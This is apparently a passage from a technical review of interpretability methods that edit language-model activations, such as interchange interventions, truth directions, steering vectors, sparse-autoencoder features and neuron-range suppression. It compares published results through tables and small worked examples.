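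The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to a unit vector, as the other formulas assume, the swap gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this example the problem disappears. The test still fails, because the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the good one. The example illustrates the illusion well, but it can't show whether the test detects it, because the small network has only one direction that affects its output and whatever remains after the removal must point along that direction.

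Their second objection is that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block made the model choose the wrong name in only 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the reduction in log odds, because it can be large without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference halves but the model still favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by noting that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three with effects of this size could together change it. This defence is fair, since GPT-2 initially favoured the right name strongly, by about 33 to 1.

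The experiments on facts are weaker evidence because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may do no more than return the other sentence's answer. To be convincing, a direction would have to work on facts outside the training data.

The deepest disagreement is over whether the effect is an illusion. In the small network, we can also describe the first two units by their sum and their difference, which both vary with the input and contribute x and −x to the output. In these terms, the network computes x − x + x, and the "misleading" swap changes one of two real signals that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues consider such structure a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is possible but think it unlikely that so many strong signals would cancel exactly, especially since the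 effect persists with random weights.

For locating a property, the second view is more convincing. Even if the cancelling signals exist, they don't explain why the unedited model gives its answer. Both sides agree on where the property is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swapping along a direction in the full activation after layer 8 produced the expected answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the feed-forward block. They traced the information to several attention heads working together, because no single head in that layer had any effect.

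### Activations the model never produces

An unnatural activation isn't enough reason to reject a swap. In the small network, the activation (3, 2, 1) can't arise from any input, because the second unit is always zero. But the good swap gives (1, 0, 5), which can't arise either, because the first and third units are always equal. This activation is even further from the nearest natural one, at a distance of 2.8 compared with 2.4. The good swap is harmless because the mismatch is in a unit that the output ignores.

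So taking values from real sentences doesn't guarantee realistic activations. Grant and colleagues found that DAS was among the edits that moved activations outside their normal range, and they proposed an extra training loss to keep activations closer to that range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this loss reduces overall deviation without targeting the harmful part. The paper creates cases where the harmful edits are known and scores detection methods against them. This approach seems right, since distance alone would have favoured the wrong swap in the small network.

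### Maps that are too flexible

A linear rotation gives DAS enough freedom to make a model output "dog". Geiger and colleagues saw the same effect in an untrained network that performed at chance on its task. DAS could not control a small untrained network, but it succeeded more often when they made the hidden layer far larger than the input, because the larger layer contained more random mechanisms to choose from.

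If the map can be nonlinear, there may be no limit to what it can match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it, and return an activation that leads to the desired answer. The swap then succeeds perfectly even if the network itself doesn't run the algorithm.

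Restricting the map to rotations avoids this, but it assumes that the model stores its properties linearly, which is part of what the experimenter wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about the new versions of DAS and ask for more controls. The version with only tanh did as well as the one with a neural network, which is somewhat reassuring because the gain evidently didn't require the extra flexibility.

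*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls methods like DAS "what-then-where" because the experimenter first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. A high score means the proposed algorithm fits, but another might fit just as well.

### Which property did the swap change?

A successful swap on new sentences shows that the subspace is enough to control the answer. To conclude that the model normally uses it, we also need to show that swapping the whole activation has a comparable effect, and that the method fails on arbitrary answers and untrained models. For subject number in Pythia, swapping the whole activation did have a comparable effect, and simpler methods that find a direction without training on the output worked almost as well as DAS.

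Even then, the subspace may contain something other than the property the experimenter hypothesized. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". The proposed binary property was whether the word that differs in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second, as "taxi" implies "car". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace for which every swap gave the expected answer.

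They then trained a second rotation inside this subspace to look for a part that encoded only the first word's identity. Swapping only that part gave the expected answer in 97 to 98% of cases. The subspace apparently stored the two words, "taxi" and "car", and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same check failed in a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, with about 50% accuracy. That network therefore seemed to store whether two objects were equal without storing which objects they were. Both networks had passed the original swapping test, scoring 99 to 100%.

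## True or false, yes or no: flipping a model's judgement

Researchers studying truth may also mistake another property for it. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a likely sentence, and "Paris" and "France" often occur together. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could encode any of these properties.

### Making a false statement count as true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether such a direction controls whether Llama-2 models judge a statement true or false. They used short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They added "not" to some of them, which helps separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.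 Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

The researchers used activation patching to find where to edit. They ran a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The model's verdict shifted when they did this at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They took the activations at the end of the statement to represent whether it was true.

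The edit adds a truth direction to these activations if the statement is false and subtracts it if the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, as measured by its probe, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. With the difference in means, this is the translation h + μ₂ − μ₁ that Singh and colleagues later studied. For false statements, the effect is

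score = (edited − false) / (true − false)

where each term is an average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model is as confident as it is about real true statements. At about 0.5, it would typically be undecided, so only higher scores suggest a flip. The edited statements were all about Spanish words, while the directions came from other texts.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
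|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Classifier | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Classifier | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Classifier | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

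In the 13B model, the difference in means almost completely reversed the verdicts, while the classifier's direction at best made "true" and "false" about equally likely. Yet both methods were about equally good at recognising true translations. Marks and Tegmark explain the gap in their effects by noting that trained classifiers tend to tilt away from other features, such as the topic.

The scaling adds to the disadvantage by shortening the edit along the classifier's direction. The edit then closes only cos²θ of the gap between the averages, where θ is the angle between that direction and the difference in means. But scaling can't be the whole explanation, because truth probes were still weaker when Sadeghi and Becker matched the edits' side effects.

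Adding negated statements helped cancel an unwanted feature. Suppose the direction from plain city statements is t + a, where t is truth and a is the association between a city and a country. A strong association makes a negated statement false, so the direction from negated statements is t − a. Averaging the two directions cancels a and leaves t.

The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution, because their direction came from text without factual claims that ended in either a very likely or a less likely word. As a truth probe, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets, yet its difference-in-means version had a large effect on the verdicts. In the Spanish test, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so the edit may have worked by making the translations seem more expected. Editing negated statements would have shown whether truth or probability was responsible,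 because the two explanations predict opposite results there.

Tracking truth as well as likelihood can help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

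### Negation, harder questions and newer models

The meaning of a truth direction can change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain city statements in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which used one selected layer per model, also found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes.

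Poulis and colleagues didn't edit any activations, but their result suggests that adding the early direction to "The city of Paris is not in France" would strengthen the association between Paris and France. This would probably make the statement seem more clearly false.

Later layers don't have one direction for all judgements either. A probe trained on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes for simple sums also failed on sums with more steps. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A direction learned from plain text may therefore differ from the one the model uses to give a verdict, although Marks and Tegmark's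 directions still worked after a change of prompt.

Verdicts can be flipped in newer models too. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing activations along the difference in means at the best layer and strength switched answers between "True" and "False" in almost all cases, except in Qwen on most datasets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, got a much less favourable result for the difference in means across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They edited the models' activations on unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and tested whether this raised the probability of "Latvia" more than that of a random word. The difference in means had the weakest effect of the four directions tested, at 0.155 on a standardised scale. Their own probe, which learns separate directions for true, false and neither, reached 0.439,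 and an older method that separates truth from negation reached 0.411.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Marks and Tegmark had the model judge whether a finished statement was true. Naming the country that Riga is in requires a specific fact, which a general truth direction doesn't contain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Pushing along a direction for correctness changed few answers, and the sign of the push made little difference, while a direction for refusal did control whether the model began to refuse. The paper's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but it needs the relevant fact to answer correctly. Similarly, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions for particular kinds of truthfulness mostly made the model more confident in answers it already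 had right.

Truth also has a natural neutral state, since a model may have no information about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included statements about invented places, and ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified them as true or false. The directions for "true" and "false" spanned almost two full dimensions rather than being opposites. In a simplified picture, let (1, 0) be true, (0, 1) false and (0, 0) unknown. A reflection along the line between true and false swaps them and leaves unknown unchanged. Erasure moves both true and false to (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of the two, which is different from unknown.

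### Causal Tongue-Tie

A model's activations can also encode the right answer when its output is wrong. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in short stories, some of which contradict common sense. In one, smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, linear probes were at least 97% accurate at recovering the answer that the story supported. The models gave that answer only 35 to 53% of the time.

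To find out whether the models use the direction, Ding and Zhang paired questions with their reverses, such as "Does smoking cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause smoking?". They took the main direction of the differences between the paired activations, using stories that agree with common sense. All the edits below change the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token, after layer 27.

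Their first edit erased the direction by setting its coordinate to zero. For 30 pairs, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between the two questions. The edit reduced this divergence by 96%, from 0.172 to about 0.006. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible words, that would be like the probabilities of "Yes" for the two questions changing from 65% and 36% to 65% and 60%. Erasing a direction learned from nonsense stories reduced the divergence by 32%, LEACE reduced it by 22%, and erasing a random direction changed it by less than 1%.

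This shows that the direction accounts for most of the difference between the two outputs. It doesn't show that the model compares the questions, because the model processes them in separate runs. Much of the effect also follows from the experiment's design. Ding and Zhang chose the direction to capture the difference between paired activations, and layer 27 is the model's last, so only the final normalisation and the output layer come after it.

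The second edit moved the coordinate to a value more typical of stories that agree with common sense. On 80 stories that contradict common sense, accuracy went from 50% to 51%, and to 49% with a stronger push. Reversing every answer would also leave accuracy at 50%, so the share of "Yes" answers is a more informative measure. A complete reversal would have lowered that share from 67.5% to 32.5%, but it rose to 68.8%, or 71.3% with the stronger push.

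So the answers hardly changed, but the test was weak. Ding and Zhang say the edit copied the coordinate from the paired question, which would be a flip. But the targets they list are group averages, and each target was the same for every story, whatever its correct answer. Using a fixed target removes the coordinate's information about the individual story, much as an erasure with a different neutral point would. The push was also small, since the two groups' averages differed by only 2.2, whereas the first edit had moved a typical coordinate by about 26.

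The third edit was made on the 42 stories that the model had answered wrongly. It replaced the whole activation with one from a donor story that agrees with common sense and that the model had answered correctly. Almost all donor stories had the same causal structure as the original.

| Edit | Correct answers out of 42 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the story's own activation | 0 | 0.000 |
| Add the average difference between donors and recipients | 8 | 0.190 |
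| Copy a random story's activation | 13 | 0.310 |
| Copy the matched story's activation | 24 | 0.571 |

The score is the share of stories the model now answers correctly. Since every answer was wrong at first and only two were possible, it is also the share of answers that flipped. The confidence intervals, 0.43 to 0.71 for matched donors and 0.17 to 0.45 for random donors, overlap slightly.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. After the last layer, the model's next word depends only on the activation that Ding and Zhang replaced, so the copy makes the model give the donor's answer. The 0.571 therefore mainly reflects how often the donor and the recipient had the same correct answer. Copying at an earlier layer would reveal more about where the model computes its answer.

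### Necessary but not sufficient

A direction can be necessary for a computation without being sufficient to reverse its result, although these experiments don't establish this. Suppose a model answers "Yes" if a + 3b is positive, where a is the evidence in the story and b is common sense. Two paired questions have opposite evidence, but common sense favours "No" for both.

| Edit | First question (a = 1, b = −1) | Second question (a = −1, b = −1) |
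|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −4 |
| Erase a | −3 | −3 |
| Reflect a | −4 | −2 |
| Copy an activation with a = 1, b = 1 | 4 | 4 |

Erasing the direction a makes the model's outputs for the two questions identical, so the model needs this direction to tell them apart. Reflecting a swaps the questions' scores, but the model still answers "No" to both. Copying a whole activation from a question where common sense favours "Yes" changes the answer because it also replaces b.

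If a direction contributes s to the score and everything else contributes r, a reflection changes the score from r + s to r − s. The answer flips only if s is larger than r in absolute value. This may be why subject number is easier to flip than a causal judgement. Often little besides the subject's number determines the form of the verb, while common sense can strongly favour one answer to a causal question.

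Ding and Zhang found some support for this by changing the form of the question. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer supported by the story in only 26% of cases when asked whether one thing caused the other, but in 99% when asked to choose between two arrows showing the direction of cause. The information could evidently reach the output when the question was less likely to trigger a commonsense "No".

The strength of the competing evidence may also differ between models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied answers that seem to be determined before a model writes out its reasoning. Pushing along a probe's direction flipped these answers more often than pushing along perpendicular directions, which also had some effect. In a model trained for reasoning, both kinds of push rarely flipped the answer.

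A direction can also be sufficient without being necessary, like the subspace in Schiffman's names task, where reflection worked but erasure did little.

### When detecting a concept means suppressing it

Some directions detect a concept reliably but push the model's behaviour the opposite way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean outputs on texts with and without the concept, then added different multiples of that difference while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

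Adding a concept's steering vector should strengthen the concept. Adding an *inverted steering vector* weakens it, and subtracting the vector strengthens it. One such vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had a detection score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but the answers became less wealth-seeking as the researchers added more of it.

Torop and colleagues selected three inverted and three regular vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, so the 45 vectors of each kind don't show how common inversion is. In a full count in Gemma, 42 of the 529 heads that detected a concept well had a strong inverted effect, and 52 had a strong regular one. Of 91 whole-layer outputs, none had a strong inverted effect and nine had a strong regular one.

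A simple circuit could produce this pattern. Let a concept c be 1 when present and −1 when absent. One path carries 3c and a head carries c, but later layers subtract the head's output:

output = 3c − c = 2c

The head detects the concept perfectly, but increasing its output weakens the concept. Reflecting it gives 3c + c = 4c, which strengthens the concept instead of reversing it. Across both coordinates, the difference in means is (6, 2), and adding it raises the output by 6 − 2 = 4. This agrees with the difference-in-means theorem, which applies to a predictor's whole input, and it would explain why inversion is rarer in whole layers.

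Torop and colleagues found a trace of the mechanism in later heads, though they don't claim to have found the mechanism itself. Adding an inverted vector usually moved the activations of these heads as if the concept were absent, even before the model generated any text. The sign of this response distinguished inverted from regular vectors with 82% accuracy.

Reversing the vectors with a negative response also improved an older steering method, which adds the vectors of the heads that detect the concept best. The reversal gave better results in 27 of 30 tests. When the aim was to make Gemma refuse more, the original method raised its refusal rating only from 2.45 to 2.48 on a scale of 1 to 4. Leaving out the vectors with a negative response raised it to 2.73, and reversing them raised it to 3.18.

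### Why an edit may fail to reverse a judgement

When a property can be read from a model's activations but flipping it there doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have another copy of the property. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, that copy can't be at another word, because the output layer reads only the activation they edited. The remaining influence must come from other directions in that activation, such as one for common sense. Marks and Tegmark edited all the activations in the group they had located, which left fewer copies untouched.

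Later layers may also restore the property after an edit. This can't have happened after layer 27 in Qwen, which is the last layer, but it could happen after edits in earlier layers. Experimenters can check by measuring the property again in later layers, as Torop and colleagues did. They found that later heads didn't restore the original value, and that the inverted vectors moved those heads in the opposite direction from the one the label suggested.

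The label may not match the variable the model uses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, though a model that has never encountered Bissau may not represent it as false. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label was partly confounded with the format of the question. Probes trained on one wording were right only 67% of the time on average with other wordings, so they may have partly detected the wording.

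In early layers, the probe classifies negated statements backward, probably because it detects an association between a city and a country rather than truth. Flipping that association would make a plain false statement look true, as intended, but would have the opposite effect on a statement containing "not".

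## Editing single features, neuron ranges and signs

Some researchers edit single neurons, or features that another network has learned without labels, rather than fit a direction to labelled sentences. They still need labelled texts to choose which neurons or features to edit, and the edit is less precise when these also encode many other properties.

### Changing one feature during translation

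A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features:

h = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + e

Each v is a unit direction that is fixed across activations, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Almost all the strengths are zero. The vector b is a constant, and e is whatever the features don't capture. Training requires no labels, because the network only has to reproduce activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

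In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They found that languages often share features for the same grammatical property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

They then edited one feature at a time during translations between English, French, German and Turkish. The properties were tense (past or present), number and gender, except that Turkish has no grammatical gender. The edit gives a feature a new strength t and leaves everything else alone, including the error term:

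h′ = h + (t − f)v

The researchers set t to a multiple of the highest strength they had recorded for the feature. For example, if a plural feature is off and its highest recorded strength is 8, a multiplier of 2 moves the activation by 16. They edited only the last token at each step, since editing more tokens could ruin the output.

Editing a single feature can flip a property by setting the feature's strength. Reflecting the strength would make little sense, because it can't be negative and zero means that the feature is absent. To make a singular subject plural, we can switch on a plural feature. To make a plural subject singular, we can either switch that feature off, which works only if the model treats the singular as the default, or switch on a separate singular feature.

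To measure success, Brinkmann and colleagues fed the translations made with and without the edit back into the unedited model and used probes to identify the grammatical properties of both. They counted a flip if the target property had changed. Each setting had 64 examples. Changing one feature was often enough, for instance to replace a feminine pronoun with a masculine one, but for some concepts it often failed.

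They measure interference by the share of translation pairs in which no other probe's prediction changed. By this measure, side effects were rare. However, an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score, as it also does on the selectivity measure that Canby and colleagues used, so the result means little without the success rate.

Side effects are more likely when two concepts share features. On average, the sets of multilingual features for two grammatical values overlapped by 13.9%, but those for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both, such as French "il". Editing a shared feature to change a word's number could change its gender.

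Some edits also produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The researchers had to tune the edit strength for each concept and language, and they usually needed strengths beyond any that the model produces naturally. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translation.

### Editing a neuron only within a range

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 on sports news and 7 on business news, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Setting the activation to zero removes evidence of sports, but it also changes the activation by about 7 on business news. Switching off a whole neuron is therefore a coarse way to remove one concept.

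Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked at how often this problem arises. For each concept, they selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the largest average values, ignoring sign. The selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Some of the shared neurons may have large values on every text, regardless of sentiment, but zeroing them would still disturb the model's processing of both kinds of review.

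Their method, NeuronLens, uses the fact that a neuron's values for one concept roughly follow a bell curve. It changes the neuron only if its current value lies in the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on texts with the target concept. For a normal distribution, this covers about 99% of the concept's values. In the example, the range for sports is 7.5 to 12.5. The method sets a value of 10 to zero and leaves a value of 7 alone. But 31% of business texts have values above 7.5, and it sets those to zero as well.

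Haider and colleagues edited the second-to-last layer and measured how much accuracy each model lost on the target topic and on the other topics. The table gives the losses in percentage points, and negative numbers are gains.

| Model and task | Target: whole neurons | Target: range only | Others: whole neurons | Others: range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 27.1 | 26.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
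| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Editing only a range of each neuron's activations affected the target topic about as much as switching off whole neurons, and did less damage to other topics in GPT-2 and Llama. Llama still lost two thirds of its accuracy on encyclopedia topics that the edit was supposed to spare, so the method is selective only compared with switching off whole neurons.

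The reason is probably that Llama's ranges overlap much more than BERT's. Haider and colleagues compared each neuron's values for every pair of encyclopedia topics. The values overlapped by less than a quarter in 86% of the comparisons for BERT, but in only 27% for Llama. BERT had been trained on the classification task, which rewards a model for separating the topics, while Llama worked from a few examples in its prompt.

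The effect on ordinary text was clearer. Llama's perplexity was 7.0 without an edit, 7.9 to 8.1 after zeroing only the ranges, and 11.6 to 12.8 after zeroing whole neurons. Replacing whole neurons with their average value on Wikipedia raised perplexity even more than zeroing them, by 7.4 to 8.8 points in the encyclopedia task compared with 5.2. An average is therefore not always a safer replacement than zero, at least when an edit changes 30% of the neurons at once.

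Haider and colleagues also tried a softer edit, *adaptive dampening*, which multiplies a value x inside the range by

0.5 × |x − μ| / 2.5σ

This sets the most typical values to zero and halves those at the edge of the range. Perplexity in the encyclopedia task then rose by only 0.4 to 0.6.

On two datasets of positive and negative reviews, both whole-neuron and range edits lowered accuracy on the target only moderately. The researchers suggest that models store such broad binary concepts redundantly. Another likely reason is that the edits suppress a value without flipping it. Zeroing the evidence for "positive" doesn't add evidence for "negative", so a model choosing between the two may still often pick the right one. On verb forms such as "do" and "does", range edits worked about as well as switching off whole neurons and did less damage to other words.

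For comparison, the researchers erased the difference in means from one of Llama's middle layers. This ruined the model's answers for all classes and greatly raised perplexity. However, it is weak evidence against linear erasure, because they set the coordinate to zero without looking for a neutral point, which had also caused problems for Karvonen and Marks.

### Suppressing a value in proportion to its probability

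Inside the range, NeuronLens treats a value of 8 like a value of 10, although 8 is more typical of business than of sports. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a method that takes this into account, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a value x signals the target concept c:

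P(c | x) = p(x | c) P(c) / Σ p(x | cₘ) P(cₘ)

The sum runs over all the concepts in the dataset, and p(x | c) is how often the neuron takes values near x on texts with concept c. APP assumes that all concepts are equally common, so the terms P(c) cancel. It then shrinks the value by that probability, but only inside the same range of 2.5 standard deviations:

x′ = (1 − P(c | x)) x

In the example with sports and business, a value of 8 is two standard deviations from the sports average and one from the business average. The bell curves have heights of 0.054 and 0.242 there, so the probability of sports is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.242) = 0.18, and APP reduces 8 to 6.5.

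| Original value | Probability of sports | Range set to zero | Adaptive dampening | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The assumption that concepts are equally common can affect the result. If only one text in ten were about sports, the probability at 8.5 would be 10%, and APP would shrink the value much less.

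A new probe can still read the concept after these edits, as it can after the soft filter that Razdan and Balamurugan tested. In the example, the best probe on this neuron tells sports from business with 93% accuracy before the edit. After APP, sports texts mostly have values near 0 and business texts mostly have values near 7, so a new probe would still get about 93% right. After zeroing the range, it would get 84%. The edits work because later layers learned to treat a value of 10 as indicating sports and aren't retrained after the edit.

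Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with four other methods on neurons and sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B. One of these, AURA, shrinks each neuron by a fixed factor that depends on how well the neuron detects the concept. Their main score is the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. The table shows the results for suppressing one of four parts of speech, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, of which about 93 are active at a time.

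| Method | Neurons: score | Neurons: rise in perplexity | Features: score | Features: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 22.4 | 0.57 | 30.2 | 0.34 |
| AURA | 6.3 | 1.20 | 40.6 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive dampening | 15.7 | 1.16 | 9.5 | 0.53 |
| Range set to zero | 15.1 | 2.26 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
| Whole unit set to zero | 11.5 | 22.87 | 0.0 | 1.71 |

Across five datasets and five kinds of unit (the neurons and four autoencoders), APP always raised perplexity the least. AURA had the best score in 14 of the 25 comparisons, and APP came first or second in 23. APP may raise perplexity less partly because it edits less. For encyclopedia topics in Gemma's neurons, it raised perplexity by only 0.08, but its score was 11.3, compared with 16.9 for zeroing whole neurons.

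The score also combines the loss on the target with the loss on the others, which an experimenter may want to know separately. A loss of 40 points on the target and 10 on the others gives the same score as a loss of 30 on the target and none on the others. The score of 0.0 in the table means only that the edit hurt the target no more than the others.

Autoencoder features made the gentler edits more precise but didn't eliminate shared units. Fereidouni and colleagues selected the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the selected neurons were selected for all four, compared with about 18% of the selected features from an autoencoder with 16,000 features. APP scored higher on features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while zeroing whole units scored higher on features in only 19. Better-separated features therefore help mainly when the edit depends on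 the feature's value.

The researchers also measured separability, meaning how distinct a unit's values are for different concepts. Separability correlated at 0.77 with the average score of the four gentler methods and at 0.66 with the score for zeroing whole units. This supports the idea that overlap between concepts causes many of the side effects, though the comparison mixes two models and several datasets, which may differ in other ways.

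### Reversing signs in the raw dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use only the sign of each neuron's value. They studied four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When they replaced every number in the final activation with 1 or −1, the model's original prediction was still among its top five words in 56 to 94% of cases. When they shuffled the signs, the original prediction was never in the top five.

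They build a concept's sign pattern in three steps:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, after the usual marker for the start of a text, and record the sign of each coordinate.
2. Choose about 50 example words for the concept, such as names of animals. For each coordinate, find the share of examples with a positive value, p, and the share of all other tokens with a positive value, q.
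3. Give the coordinate the score (1 + |p − q|) / 2. Keep it if the score is high enough, and record the sign that is more typical of the concept.

If a coordinate is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens, its score is 0.8 and its expected sign is positive. The threshold was 0.75 for detecting concepts and 0.6 for the main editing experiment, so the edits included many coordinates only weakly related to the concept.

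The edit gives each coordinate in the pattern the opposite of its expected sign and keeps its size:

h′ = −s |h|

where s is the expected sign, 1 or −1. This is the same rule as AlterRep's at its normal strength, applied to the model's own coordinates and not to eight fitted directions.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested five concepts in each model (animals, numbers, colours, food and countries) and measured the change in each concept's *logits*, the scores that the model converts into word probabilities. If all other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides a word's odds by about 150. The first column of results leaves out two cases that did not respond.

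| Model | Concept's own signs reversed | Random coordinates reversed | Another concept's signs, without shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −10.1 to −13.9 | 0.0 to −3.2 | −0.2 to −0.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −19.1 to −24.5 | −2.0 to −4.3 | −1.5 to −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.1 to −7.2 | −1.1 to −3.9 | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.1 to −9.0 | 0.0 to −2.2 | 0.0 to −0.8 |

The two exceptions were animals in Mistral, where the logits fell by only 1.9, and countries in Qwen3-32B, where they rose by 1.2. The researchers describe the effects of random reversals as roughly zero, but some were considerable. For countries in Mistral, random reversals lowered the logits by 3.9, compared with 6.2 for the concept's own pattern. The evidence for a specific effect is much stronger in Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma.

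The last column explains how an edit to one concept can harm another. The patterns for two concepts share about 35% of their coordinates, so reversing the signs for food also reverses part of the pattern for animals. When Nalagatla and colleagues left out the shared coordinates, the edit generally had no more effect on the other concept than a random reversal of the same size. This is good evidence that the overlap causes the interference. The full edit is still not selective, because it includes the shared coordinates.

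The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, reversing signs at layer 48 didn't affect the logits but reversing them at layer 60 did, even though the signs detected concepts about equally well at both layers. The researchers attribute this to the layers in between rebuilding the pattern from earlier context. In Gemma, which had the largest drops, they edited the output of the last layer, so no later layer could rebuild the pattern.

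Although the edit reverses signs, it only suppresses a concept, making animal words less likely without specifying what should replace them. The opposite edit, which gives every coordinate its expected sign, had little effect. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that most of the important coordinates already have that sign. Because this edit changes so little, it is also a weak control.

To make a model write about a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues used a different set of coordinates, derived from the output weights of the concept's words. Adding a signal in these coordinates to the attention layers produced fluent text about the chosen concept in 60 to 77% of trials. The coordinates that best detect a concept had almost no correlation with those that produce it (0.01 to 0.11). They tested suppression only on logits, so it is unclear whether a model can still write fluently after the signs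 are reversed.

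## Properties that are not stored along straight lines

Nalagatla and colleagues choose coordinates by checking whether each one, taken alone, tends to have a different sign for the concept's words. But a property can depend on how two coordinates combine, so that neither is informative by itself. Methods that compare averages can't find such a property, even if a nonlinear probe can detect it perfectly.

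### Equal averages

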